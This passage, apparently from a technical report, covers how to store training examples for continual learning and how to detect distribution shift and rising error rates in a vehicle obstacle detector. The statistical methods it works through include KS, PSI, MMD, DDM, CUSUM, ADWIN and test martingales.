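*Quotas* reserve space for each class or condition. *Information-theoretic Online Memory Selection for Continual Learning* (2022) describes one such rule, which Chrysakis and Moens published in 2020. When the store is full, the software finds the class with the most stored examples. If a new example belongs to a smaller class, it replaces a random example from the largest class. If it belongs to the largest class, the software uses reservoir sampling within that class to decide whether to store it.

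Most tests of quotas come from continual learning, in which a model learns a sequence of tasks and trains on stored examples of earlier ones so that it doesn't forget them. In *CARES*, Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues (2026) split 100 classes of small images into 20 tasks and limited the store to 100 images. When some classes were much more common than others, choosing which images to store at random gave a final accuracy of 44.7%. Giving each class an equal share of the store, and choosing at random within each class, raised this to 52.9%. When the classes were equally common, equal shares raised accuracy only from 59.0% to 59.5%.

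In *Beyond Class Marginals*, Dai, Roongjirarat and Ye (2026) found a smaller gain from balanced storage, using a store of 5,120 images and a stream in which the most common class in each task had ten times as many examples as the rarest. Balanced storage cut the ratio between the largest and smallest classes in the store from 15.4 to 1.02 and raised accuracy from 9.4% to 11.3%. These accuracies are low because the model started untrained and went through the stream only once. Leaving the reservoir unchanged and drawing training examples evenly by class gave almost the same accuracy, 11.2%. The yard therefore doesn't need to distort its random buffer to get balanced training data, as long as the rare classes are still stored somewhere.

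A store filled by quotas doesn't show how common each class is in ordinary operation, unless the software also counts how many frames of each class went by. In a store of fixed size, every new category also shrinks the share of the older ones, as *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) describes for detectors that must recognise the output of more and more image generators. If each class has a fixed number of places, the store has to grow with each new class, a drawback that *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* (2026) points out in such methods. Dividing the yard's frames by three classes, four kinds of weather, three levels of light and 20 bays makes 720 categories, or about 139 places each in a store of 100,000. Many categories would stay empty while others had more frames than places. *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning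 Reservoir Sampling* (2020) instead sets each class's target share from its running frequency and deletes mainly from the class furthest above its target.

*Removing near-duplicates* frees space without touching rare cases. Reis and colleagues warn that many highly similar examples can cause overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. To measure similarity, Shanbhag and colleagues pass each image through a fixed, previously trained network and compare the embeddings z. Within each class, they look for a subset S that makes this sum large:

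F(S) = Σᵢ max over j in S of [sⱼ × sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)]

Each candidate i contributes to the sum according to the stored image j that represents it best, so once the store has one frame of the foil-wrapped trailer, adding a second would hardly raise the sum. The factor sⱼ reduces the weight of images in crowded regions and of isolated images.

Without quotas, the weights raised accuracy on the uneven stream only slightly, from 46.3% with all sⱼ set to 1 to 46.7%. With quotas, accuracy was 55.1% with all sⱼ set to 1 and 54.9% with the weights, so the weights did not help. They may even harm a critical buffer, because an isolated frame could be the only picture of a loose horse.

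Removing duplicates loses information about how often something happened and how long it lasted. For example, it could reduce a dangerous run of five frames in which the system missed the same person to one frame. The yard should store such a run whole, as a single item. For other duplicates, it should keep a count of the frames it deletes.

### How store size affects rare classes

Dai and colleagues varied the size of the store on their uneven stream of 100 classes and counted how often the store lost all its inputs from a class. The accuracies are for training batches drawn evenly by class.

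| Places in the store | Disappearances of a class per run | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16.1 | 8.4% |
| 500 | 5.9 | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 10.8% |
| 2,000 | 0.3 | 10.9% |
| 5,120 | 0 | 11.0% |

Extra space added little once disappearances had become uncommon. The benefit of extra space also depends on how the model uses the stored data. *H2C* (2025), a study of predicting the paths of road users, found that larger stores reduced forgetting under two training methods but made little difference under a third.

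If a kind of frame makes up a share q of the stream, a reservoir of n places holds nq such frames on average, and the probability that it holds none is about e^(−nq). For frames showing people behind trailers, q is 0.00002, so the chance of having no example is 82% with 10,000 places, 14% with 100,000, and below 0.01% with 500,000. A quota of 500 places in the critical buffer would hold 25 days' worth of these frames if the triggers caught them all.

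### A recorder on the vehicle

Bally, Schötz and Limbrunner built a recorder that runs triggers on the vehicle (*A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training*, 2026). Engineers write each trigger as a small function that can start or stop recording, and a server distributes it to the vehicles. A coordinating program on the vehicle runs each function in its own isolated process. A function runs at fixed intervals or whenever data arrive from one chosen sensor.

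The recorder copies each camera image once into a memory slot reserved in advance, where the function reads it directly. Reserving the slots makes memory use predictable for large data streams. Smaller data, such as acceleration readings, go into a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory in which new values overwrite the oldest.

Bally and colleagues tested three functions on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small, inexpensive computer, and measured the time from when data arrived to the recording decision. For comparison, they wrote the same functions as ordinary Python programs for ROS 2, a common software platform for robots.

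| Function | Recorder: mean | Recorder: 95th percentile | Ordinary program: mean | Ordinary program: 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough road, from acceleration | 0.9 ms | 1.2 ms | 1.7 ms | 4.1 ms |
| Braking in the dark, from acceleration and camera | 43 ms | 50 ms | 71 ms | 387 ms |
| Person or bicycle, from a neural network | 192 ms | 721 ms | 532 ms | 663 ms |

The simple rules are fast enough to run on every frame. The neural network can barely keep up with a yard vehicle that records a frame every 200 milliseconds. One decision in twenty took more than 721 milliseconds, by which time three more frames would have arrived, and the slowest took 898. The vehicle would therefore need to keep each image for at least a second before deleting it. The network also brought the computer close to its memory limit, so the yard would do better to base triggers on the output of the obstacle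 detector already running on each vehicle. The test replayed 603 camera images and 1,146 motion readings on a bench. Bally and colleagues left trials in a moving vehicle for future work, along with tests of laser scanners, which produce far more data.

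## Testing for shift when there are no labels

Until labels arrive, a drift detector can use only the frames in the sliding window and whatever the model computes from them. It raises an alarm if they differ from the reference sample by more than chance would explain.

### One comparison, step by step

SafeML, a software library for monitoring classifiers in operation, makes this comparison as follows.

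1. During development, the software goes through the labelled training data class by class. For each feature (a number describing the input, such as the brightness of one pixel), it stores the empirical distribution F(z), which is the share of the class's examples in which the feature is at most z.
2. In operation, a buffer collects incoming inputs until it holds enough of them. In the yard, the sliding window does this job.
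3. The software groups the collected inputs by the label the classifier predicts, since nobody knows the true labels yet.
4. For each group and feature, it measures the distance between the new empirical distribution and the stored one for the same class.
5. A bootstrap shows whether chance could explain the distance. The software pools the two samples, draws two new samples of the original sizes from the pool, and measures the distance between them. It repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions that give a distance at least as large as the observed one, and the software drops any distance with a p-value of 0.05 or more.
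6. The software compares the remaining distances with thresholds that experts chose beforehand. If they are small, the system accepts the classifier's answers and logs the result. If they are slightly too large, it collects more data, and if they are far too large, it hands over to a person.

Grouping by predicted label helps expose errors. If the detector mistakes people in white overalls for a snowy path, the frames showing them end up in the "clear path" group and make it less like the stored "clear path" group.

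In *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues added the bootstrap to the method and tried it on photographs of German traffic signs. Each image had 30 × 30 pixels in three colours, or 2,700 features, and the buffer held 15 images. For the 60 km/h sign, the largest distances were in the middle of the image, and dropping distances with high p-values removed the background. However, about 135 of the 2,700 features would have p-values below 0.05 even if nothing had changed, and the study describes no correction for this.

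Filling the buffer also takes time, so the method may react too late to a sudden shift, as Aslansefat and colleagues acknowledge. One yard vehicle records 15 frames in three seconds, but if the detector labels 1% of frames "person", collecting 15 of those takes about five minutes. The comparison therefore suits the server, while the vehicle uses its own faster monitor. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025), which feeds SafeML's distances into a risk model, lists earlier uses of SafeML, from network security to inspecting wind turbine blades.

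### Choosing the window size and the threshold

According to SafeML's *Frequently asked questions*, developers should choose both numbers themselves and check for false alarms and missed shifts in realistic scenarios. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) proposes a procedure for setting the two numbers.

A power analysis gives the sample size needed for the test. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size, expressed here as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. To detect a difference d with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each sample needs about 16/d² inputs, which is about 100 for d = 0.4 and 400 for d = 0.2.

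Farhad and colleagues tested the procedure on a simulated car, with a model that classified the driving style as safe, moderate or dangerous. The power analysis showed that they needed at most 91 samples. They added a margin of 30% and used batches of 120 frames. The simulator produced each batch in four seconds.

To set the threshold, they ran the model on labelled test data and measured the distance between the inputs it got wrong and a sample of the training data. For one of the models, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance (defined below) averaged 0.083 for wrong answers and 0.019 for right ones. They used the distance for wrong answers as the starting threshold and raised it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation. At each step, they counted how often the threshold flagged batches in which every answer was wrong, and how often it flagged batches in which 80% were right.

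For moderate driving, this gave a suitable setting for every distance measure except Kolmogorov-Smirnov. For dangerous driving, the balance between correct and false alarms was much worse. On traffic signs, right and wrong answers separated completely, but most of the wrong answers came from a type of sign that Farhad and colleagues had left out of the training data.

A threshold set this way can detect a breakdown, but the yard needs to detect a rise in the error rate from 0.5% to 0.7%. That change is much smaller than the difference between batches with no right answers and batches with 80% right answers.

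This kind of power analysis also assumes independent samples, but 120 frames from four seconds of driving are nearly identical. In the yard, 200 consecutive frames from one vehicle show 40 seconds of a single scene. A random sample from the whole fleet over a longer period would be better. It should cover the same hours as the reference sample, or the detector will raise an alarm every evening when it gets dark.

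### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and small subgroups

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two empirical distributions:

D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_win(z)|

If 30% of reference frames and 45% of window frames have a brightness of at most 80, then D is at least 0.15. (SafeML also offers the Wasserstein distance, which measures the area between the two curves and so also reflects how far the values have moved.) When m reference points and n window points come from the same distribution, D exceeds the following limit in about 5% of comparisons:

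1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

With 10,000 reference points and a window of 200, the limit is 1.36 × √0.0051, or about 0.097. When the traffic-sign study's 15 images are compared with the 1,410 training images of the 60 km/h sign, the limit is about 0.35, so the test would detect only very large changes.

Now suppose that only 1% of the yard's frames change, and let G_old and G_new be the distributions within that 1%. The difference for the whole stream is

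F_new(z) − F_old(z) = 0.01 × [G_new(z) − G_old(z)]

The bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the whole distribution moves by at most 0.01, however drastic the change is for the frames concerned. A larger window lowers the limit, but not far enough:

| Frames in the window | 5% limit with 10,000 reference points |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.097 |
| 2,000 | 0.033 |
| 20,000 | 0.017 |
| Unlimited | 0.0136 |

The reference sample also varies by chance, so no window is large enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.01 from it. With 100,000 points in both the sample and the window, the detection limit falls to about 0.006, but the test would then also flag many harmless changes of the same size.

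A test designed for one subgroup can be much more sensitive than a test of the whole distribution. When the canteen opens and the share of frames with a pedestrian rises from 1% to 3%, a window of 2,000 frames contains about 60 such frames instead of 20, and chance would rarely move the count by more than about 9. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the detector's "person" score would probably miss this change, because the distribution moves by about 0.02 and the limit is 0.033. The test uses the same limit for the whole curve, so the limit has to allow for the middle, where chance variation is largest.

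Mejia and Gornet describe a simple monitor of this kind in *Detecting shifts in your data*. It keeps a running tally of predicted labels and a score that grows as the tally departs from the expected shares. They call it far from the state of the art, and it requires someone to choose the categories in advance. People stepping out from behind trailers appear in 20 frames per million and have no label of their own, so neither test would detect a change in those frames.

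### The Population Stability Index in small windows

Banks use a different measure to check whether current borrowers still resemble those on whom they built a credit model. The Population Stability Index divides a feature into bins and compares the share of the new sample in each bin, p_j, with the share of the reference sample, q_j:

PSI = Σ (p_j − q_j) ln(p_j/q_j)

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the usual limits for the population stability index to a 1994 book by Lewis. Under these limits, a value below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 requires an investigation, and a value above 0.25 may require a new model. The limits are the same for every sample size, even though chance makes the index larger in small samples.

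The size of this effect follows from the formula. For small differences, ln(p_j/q_j) is close to (p_j − q_j)/q_j, so each bin adds about (p_j − q_j)²/q_j. If both samples come from one distribution with a share u_j in bin j, the average of (p_j − q_j)² is u_j(1 − u_j)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by u_j leaves (1 − u_j)(1/n + 1/m). The shares u_j add up to 1, so summing over the bins gives an average index of

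(bins − 1)(1/n + 1/m)

without any shift. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation*, who use the index to check online experiments at eBay, give its whole distribution. It is approximately (1/n + 1/m) times a chi-squared variable with bins − 1 degrees of freedom, which also yields a 5% limit. With ten bins and 10,000 reference points:

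| Frames in the window | Average index without a shift | 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| 200 | 0.046 | 0.086 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

A window of 50 frames would thus trigger an investigation on an average day when nothing has changed. Using more bins raises the index further. With 20 bins, it averages 0.097 for 200 frames without any shift, just below the limit of 0.10. In simulations with ten bins and 50 borrowers, Potgieter and colleagues found that the index reached 0.25 in 23.6% of runs without any shift. With 500 borrowers and a moderate shift, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of runs.

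Using the 5% limit fixes the false alarms in small windows, but in large ones a trivial change is enough to exceed it. Potgieter and colleagues therefore test whether any bin's share of the population has moved by more than a tolerance δ, and calculate the alarm limit from δ, the sample size and the bins. The yard could, for example, tolerate a change of two percentage points in each of ten brightness bins. The tolerance sets how much the inputs may change, but someone still has to work out how that change affects the errors.

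### Many features at once

An embedding of 512 numbers needs 512 Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, one for each number. At the 5% level, an average of about 26 would give a false signal in each window. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false signal at or below 5%. For a window of 200 frames, it raises the limit on each distance from 0.097 to about 0.159.

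Other methods test all the features together. *Maximum mean discrepancy* compares how similar frames are within and between the two samples. Similarity is a function κ(a, b) that equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ)

where σ sets how quickly it falls. With x and x′ standing for two different reference frames, and y and y′ for two different window frames, the discrepancy is

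MMD² = average κ(x, x′) + average κ(y, y′) − 2 × average κ(x, y)

If the average similarity is 0.60 within the reference sample, 0.62 within the window and 0.55 between the two, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. To get a p-value, the software repeatedly splits all the frames at random into groups of the original sizes and counts how often MMD² is at least 0.12. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size, and 10,200 frames form about 52 million pairs.

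The last method trains a *classifier to tell old data from new*. In *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), an influential comparison of shift tests, it works as follows. The software trains the classifier on half of the reference frames and half of the window frames, then tests it on the rest. If the two samples come from the same distribution, the classifier can only guess, and with equal numbers of each it will be right about half the time. With A as its accuracy on the held-out frames, the test is

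no shift: A = 0.5; shift: A > 0.5

The classifier would have to get at least 113 of 200 held-out yard frames right to show a shift at the 5% level. This test needs more data than the others because half of the frames go into training. But the classifier can also rank the frames by how confidently it assigns them to the new data, so an engineer can look at the top-ranked frames to see what has changed.

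### Pixels, embeddings or outputs

Raw pixels are a poor basis for testing the yard's images for shift. In the traffic-sign photographs, a given pixel usually shows the same part of the sign, so comparing it across images makes sense. With a camera on a moving vehicle, the same pixel may show asphalt in one frame and a trailer in the next. Pixel values also change with cloud cover. Aslansefat and colleagues planned to use an inner layer of the network to avoid having to align images, and Farhad and colleagues used features from the last layer for their test on traffic signs.

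The model's outputs are the smallest set of values to test. The yard's detector gives one score for each of three answers, so the Bonferroni correction raises the Kolmogorov-Smirnov limit only from 0.097 to about 0.110. In a comparison by Rabanser and colleagues, testing a classifier's output scores one by one worked best overall.

There is a mathematical reason why outputs can reveal label shift. Suppose the detector finds 99% of people and reports a person in 0.2% of the other frames. If people are in the path in a share s of frames, the share of frames labelled "person" is

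0.99s + 0.002(1 − s)

The predicted share is 1.19% when the true share s is 1%, and 3.16% when s is 3%. Each value of s gives a different predicted share, so the yard can also work backwards from the predictions to s. This assumes that people look the same as before, so that the 99% and 0.2% rates still hold. With more classes, it also requires that different mixes of labels produce different mixes of predictions, given the detector's error rates.

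However, outputs lose information. If the detector confidently labels a new kind of cargo "clear path", the scores look normal, but the embeddings may still differ. Embeddings lose information too. Rabanser and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct shifts that leave a compressed representation unchanged, although they expect such cases to be rare unless someone is attacking the system. The yard can test both outputs and embeddings, splitting the 5% allowance for false alarms equally between them.

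Averaging the outputs is riskier. In credit scoring, one customer attribute can drift towards higher risk while another drifts towards lower risk, leaving the average predicted risk unchanged (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*).

### Testing frames that triggers selected

All of these tests assume a random sample of operation, which the critical buffer isn't. If s(x) is the probability that the triggers keep frame x, the frames entering the critical buffer have the distribution

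P_crit(x) = s(x) P(x)/r

where r is the average of s(x) over all frames, or the rate at which the buffer fills. A comparison with the ordinary reference sample would therefore mostly measure s.

Comparing the critical buffer with its own past is valid as long as s stays the same. This requires the same trigger rules and thresholds, and the same detector if any trigger depends on its output. The comparison must also use frames as they arrived, because the deletion rules later change the mix. Under these conditions, a change in the buffer's contents is evidence of a change in P(x). This evidence can appear early because the buffer concentrates on rare frames that would be hard to notice in a random window.

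The fill rate r is informative under the same conditions, but its chance variation is easy to underestimate. Suppose the triggers keep 2,000 frames on a normal day and 2,300 today. If frames arrived independently, the standard deviation of the daily count would be about √2,000 ≈ 45, and today's count would be almost seven standard deviations too high. But triggered frames come in bursts. If the 2,000 frames come from 100 independent events of 20 frames each, the standard deviation is 20 × √100 = 200, and today's count is only 1.5 standard deviations above normal.

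The yard should therefore count events and divide the total by the number of frames processed, so that a quiet Sunday doesn't look like an improvement. It should also keep a separate count for each trigger, because in a combined count a rise in operator takeovers could cancel out a fall in hard braking.

### Why input tests miss some concept drift

If P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same, no test on inputs alone can detect it. The test's result depends only on inputs drawn from P(x), so each possible result is as likely after the change as before. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will still raise an alarm in 5% of windows. Adding embeddings or outputs doesn't help, because the unchanged model computes them from the same inputs.

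Suppose the yard's steel barriers look exactly like the soft dividers they replaced and appear in 2% of frames. The detector's error rate rises from 0.5% to about 2.5%, more than three times the yard's limit of 0.7%, but the alarms go off no more often than they would by chance. Similarly, in lending, Du Pisanie and colleagues note that a scorecard for debt collection may look stable while inflation or higher interest rates reduce customers' ability to pay.

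A test for shift might flag a slightly different sheen on the barriers, but it might also flag a harmless change, such as a coat of paint on the sheds. Rabanser and colleagues found a harmless shift in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right compared with those in the test set. The difference is statistically unmistakable but doesn't harm the classifier.

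### Estimating harm without labels

Tests for harmful shift, an active line of research between 2024 and 2026, are designed to avoid alarms over harmless changes. Because the new data has no labels, these tests rely on an assumption about how the old labels relate to it. Two common approaches are estimating the model's error and measuring disagreement between models.

*Estimated error* comes from a second model, which engineers train on labelled validation frames to predict how likely the detector is to err on a given frame. The average prediction over a window estimates the current error rate. In the yard, even a crude predictor based only on the error rates for good and poor light would detect the winter rise in errors. Its average would reach 0.9% in December and set off an alarm, but would stay at 0.5% when someone repaints the sheds.

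Training a predictor on labelled frames to estimate whether the detector is right works if P(y|x) hasn't changed and those frames cover the new conditions. If none of the labelled frames contain snow, the predictor has no basis for its output on snow. It also fails on the steel barriers, where it has learned from the old labels that the detector is nearly always right. Using the detector's own confidence as the predictor has the same weakness, and that confidence can also be too high.

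A general distance is a weaker basis for estimating error. *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that a classifier with a simple threshold makes more errors the more its two classes overlap. It extends this to the distance between training data and operational data, more by analogy than by proof. On an artificial dataset whose classes no straight line can separate, a straight-line classifier averaged 59% accuracy, but five of the paper's distance measures gave estimates between 76% and 99%. The later traffic-sign study therefore requires a classifier to reach high accuracy before monitoring starts. *SafeML* also warns that a small distance doesn't prove a classifier safe.

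Tests based on *model disagreement* don't need a direct estimate of error. In one version, engineers train a second detector to agree with the deployed one on the reference frames and to disagree with it on as many window frames as possible. If the second detector can disagree on far more window frames than fresh reference frames, the old labels aren't enough to determine the right answers in the window, and the deployed detector may well be wrong there. The second detector would be able to disagree on many frames with snow but probably on very few with repainted sheds.

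This approach assumes that the correct answers are consistent with the old labels. The steel barriers violate that assumption because they are obstacles but look identical to the old dividers, which were labeled "clear path". A rival model that has to match the old labels can't classify the barriers as obstacles.

Ordinary disagreement between two detectors gives a lower bound on their errors that needs no such assumption. At least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so if e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and d is the share of frames on which they disagree, then

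e₁ + e₂ ≥ d

If the 4,000 daily disagreements in the shadow-mode example rise to 20,000, at least one of the two detectors makes 10,000 or more errors a day, an error rate of at least 1%. The bound doesn't identify which detector is at fault, and it could be the one running in shadow mode.

A few labels can settle many of these cases. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the frames that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently assigns to the new data and checking the deployed model's answers on them. In their experiments, labelling 0.1% to 1% of the samples gave a good approximation of the model's accuracy. In the yard, the labeller would quickly find that the detector still handles repainted sheds correctly. The method can't single out barriers that look exactly like the old dividers, so the yard still needs its labels on randomly chosen frames.

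## Monitoring errors and testing continuously

Tests on images alone miss the yard's steel barriers, but labels reveal them, because the labeller marks "obstacle" where the obstacle detector reports "clear path". An error-based drift detector works on a stream of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each wrong answer. In the yard, this stream comes from the 500 random frames that the labeller checks each day, which contain 2.5 errors on average at the normal error rate of 0.5%.

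### Three detectors for the error stream

The *Drift Detection Method* (DDM), from 2004, follows the error rate p_t over all t frames labelled since the last reset. This estimate has a standard deviation of

s_t = √(p_t(1 − p_t)/t)

The software stores p_min and s_min, the values of p_t and s_t when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when p_t + s_t reaches p_min + 2s_min, and an alarm when it reaches p_min + 3s_min.

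Suppose the lowest point came after 10,000 frames with 50 errors. Then p_min is 0.50% and s_min is 0.07%, which puts the warning at 0.64% and the alarm at 0.71%. When the barriers arrive, the error rate jumps to 2.5%. The first day brings 12 errors, so p_t is 62/10,500, or 0.59%, and p_t + s_t is 0.67%, enough for a warning. The second day brings 13 more, which raises p_t + s_t to 0.76% and triggers the alarm. After 100,000 uneventful frames, the same jump would take four or five days to detect, because each new error moves the long-run average less.

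*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, comes from factory inspection in the 1950s. It adds up only the excess errors:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the number of errors on day t, and k lies between the normal count and the count worth detecting. December's error rate of 0.9% means 4.5 errors a day, so the yard could set k to 3.5 and the alarm at S_t = 8. In this example, winter begins on day 4:

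| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| S_t | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 9.0 |

The alarm comes on the sixth day of winter, although no single day is strong evidence. With the barriers, S_t would rise by about 9 on the first day. The *Page-Hinkley test* is similar but replaces k with the average of the stream so far plus a small tolerance. It doesn't need a baseline in advance, but a slow drift also raises the average, which partly hides the drift.

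*ADWIN* (adaptive windowing, 2007) keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the two error rates differ by more than a limit, it deletes the older part. For parts of n₀ and n₁ frames, one version of the limit is

√((2/m) σ² L) + 2L/(3m), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ and L = ln(2n/δ)

where σ² is the variance of the whole window, n is its length and δ sets the tolerance for false cuts. With 10,000 frames from before the barriers and δ = 0.01, the limit is 2.55 percentage points after two days and 2.05 after three. The actual difference is 2.0, so ADWIN makes the cut on the fourth day, and its window then contains only frames with barriers. This caution has a price. With the same 10,000 older frames, the limit stays above 0.6 points however many winter frames arrive, so ADWIN would normally miss December's rise of 0.4.

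### Late and missing labels

| Detector | What it assumes | Effect of late labels | Effect of missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | Independent errors from one unchanged model | The alarm is late, and labels that arrive after retraining may describe the old model | s_min stays large, so only a larger rise triggers an alarm |
| CUSUM, Page-Hinkley | A stable normal level, for a fixed number of labels a day | A backlog cleared in one day looks like a burst of errors | A day with few labels looks like an improvement, unless k shrinks in proportion |
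| ADWIN | Independent results in the order of recording | Labels out of order blur the boundary between old and new | The newer part takes longer to reach a useful size |

The labelling delay adds directly to the detection time. If the labeller is a week behind, DDM takes nine days to detect the shift instead of two. The barriers cause 20,000 extra wrong frames a day, so the fleet makes about 180,000 extra errors before the alarm.

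Labels missing at random only delay detection, but labels missing in a pattern can cause false or missed alarms. An operator's takeover reveals an error the same day, while randomly drawn frames may wait a week for the labeller. If both go into the same stream, the newest labels are nearly all errors and every detector raises an alarm. A labeller who skips blurred frames hides the effect of dirty lenses. The stream should therefore contain only randomly drawn frames, in the order the vehicles recorded them.

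When labels are scarce, prediction-powered estimation uses a small random sample of labelled data to correct a second model's estimate of the error rate. If that model estimates 0.7% on 100,000 unlabelled frames, but its estimate is 0.2 percentage points too low on the labelled ones, the corrected rate is 0.9%. Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to monitoring for harmful shift while limiting the probability of a false alarm.

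### Why repeating a test breaks its guarantee

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each run. If the yard runs one every day on independent data, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Repeatedly testing a growing sample also keeps raising the chance of a false alarm, but more slowly, because successive results are correlated. ADWIN's δ likewise limits the chance of a false cut at each step, not over the detector's lifetime.

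Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated coin flips that came up heads 60% of the time. They calculated an ordinary lower confidence bound, which should exceed the true value in at most 10% of cases. The bound met that limit when they calculated it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recalculated it as flips came in, it had soon exceeded the true value at least once in more than 10% of runs.

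One remedy is to split the 10% allowance among the checks with a Bonferroni correction. If each check gets half the allowance of the one before, the twentieth gets less than one in ten million, and the bounds then fail to tighten as data accumulate. Shrinking the allowance with the square of the number of checks works better, but the bounds were still looser than those from the betting method that Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend.

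### Betting against "nothing has changed"

Imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each new result. The bets are fair if nothing has changed, meaning that each one multiplies the capital by a factor b that averages 1, whatever happened before. The capital after t bets is the running product

M_t = b₁ × b₂ × … × b_t

This is a test martingale. A gambler can't expect to get rich from fair bets, so a large M_t is evidence that something has changed. Ville's inequality makes this exact:

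P(M_t ever reaches 1/a) ≤ a

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/a, and let q be the chance of ever getting there. Fair bets keep the expected capital at 1 or below. A chance q of holding 1/a contributes at least q/a to that expectation, so q/a ≤ 1 and q ≤ a. Unlike the guarantee of a fixed-level test, this bound covers repeated checks, so the yard can look at M_t after every frame for years and the total chance of a false alarm stays at or below a.

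For a = 0.01, the alarm goes off when the product reaches 100. If the product grows by 5% per input after a shift, this takes about 95 inputs, since 1.05⁹⁵ is about 103. A limit of 1,000 would be ten times as strict and would delay the alarm by only 47 inputs.

In the yard, a bet could multiply the capital by 5 after each error and by 0.98 after each correct answer. At an error rate of 0.5%, the average factor is 0.005 × 5 + 0.995 × 0.98, which equals 1 apart from rounding. At an error rate of 2.5%, the capital grows by about 2% a frame and reaches 100 after about 225 frames, which is less than half a day's labelling. This bet is a form of Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test, and it requires knowing the normal error rate.

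Without a change, however, the gambler usually loses. Over 1,000 frames without a shift, the capital typically falls to about 0.000005, and if a shift starts then, making up the loss takes almost 600 extra frames. CUSUM avoids this when it adds up the logarithms of the factors, because its floor at zero resets the capital to 1 whenever it would fall lower. But each reset adds another chance of a false alarm, so Ville's inequality no longer bounds the false-alarm probability of the whole procedure.

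The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure starts a new gambler at every step and raises an alarm when the gamblers' combined capital reaches c. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in its setting, the average time to a false alarm is then at least c inputs. With c = 20,000 and 500 labels a day, that average is at least 40 days. This guarantee is weaker than the one from Ville's inequality, but it suits an operator who can tolerate an occasional false alarm.

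Conformal test martingales remove the need to know the normal distribution. The software gives each input a score for how strange it is, such as its distance from the nearest reference input. The conformal p-value is the share of scores at least as high as the new one, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and a fair bet on low ones is

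b = 1 − (p − 0.5)

A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.

The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the data is equally likely. Video breaks this assumption. Suppose a vehicle waits in front of a foil-wrapped trailer, and each frame has a p-value of 0.05 against a fixed reference set. Each frame multiplies the capital by 1.45, so 13 frames are enough to raise an alarm. At five frames a second, the alarm comes in less than three seconds, although the vehicle has only stood still.

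### Recency prediction for robots

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by taking one random image from each episode, such as one trip down a runway. A neural network receives that image and one from a held-back reference set, in random order, and predicts which is more recent. If nothing has changed, it is right half the time, however it was trained. After each prediction, the new image joins the training data, so the network can learn to recognise a shift as it happens. An update takes less than two seconds on a laptop, and the method needs no labels.

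With S_n as the number of right guesses among n, the martingale is

M_n = e^(S_n) / ((1 + e)/2)^n

Each right guess by the network multiplies the capital by 1.46, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. The alarm goes off when the capital reaches 100, which takes at least 13 episodes starting from 1. The network has to be right more than 62% of the time for the capital to grow steadily. A network that is right 60% of the time has found a real difference but still tends to lose capital.

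Luo and colleagues tested the method on simulated aircraft that steer along a runway by camera. They trained the monitor on morning and afternoon images, then fed it evening images in chronological order. They compared the method with two conformal martingales, one using raw images and the other using features from a pre-trained network.

| Method | Episodes until the alarm | Missed shifts in 100 trials | Average time of alarm |
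|---|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14 | 0 | 5:12 pm |
| Conformal, learned features | 37 | 1 | 5:30 pm |
| Conformal, raw images | 161 | 34 | 7:25 pm |

An aircraft controlled by a network trained on morning images consistently failed to taxi down the runway after about 6:20 pm, so the first two methods gave a useful warning. In a second test, a robot floating on a granite table practised docking while the researchers added another white strip over the target after each attempt. Recency prediction raised an alarm at attempt 21, and the robot failed at attempt 30. The other two methods gave no warning before the failure. On a standard set of small photographs, however, recency prediction was the fastest for only 9 of 15 kinds of image damage. It needed 316 images to detect JPEG compression, while the conformal method with learned features needed 36.

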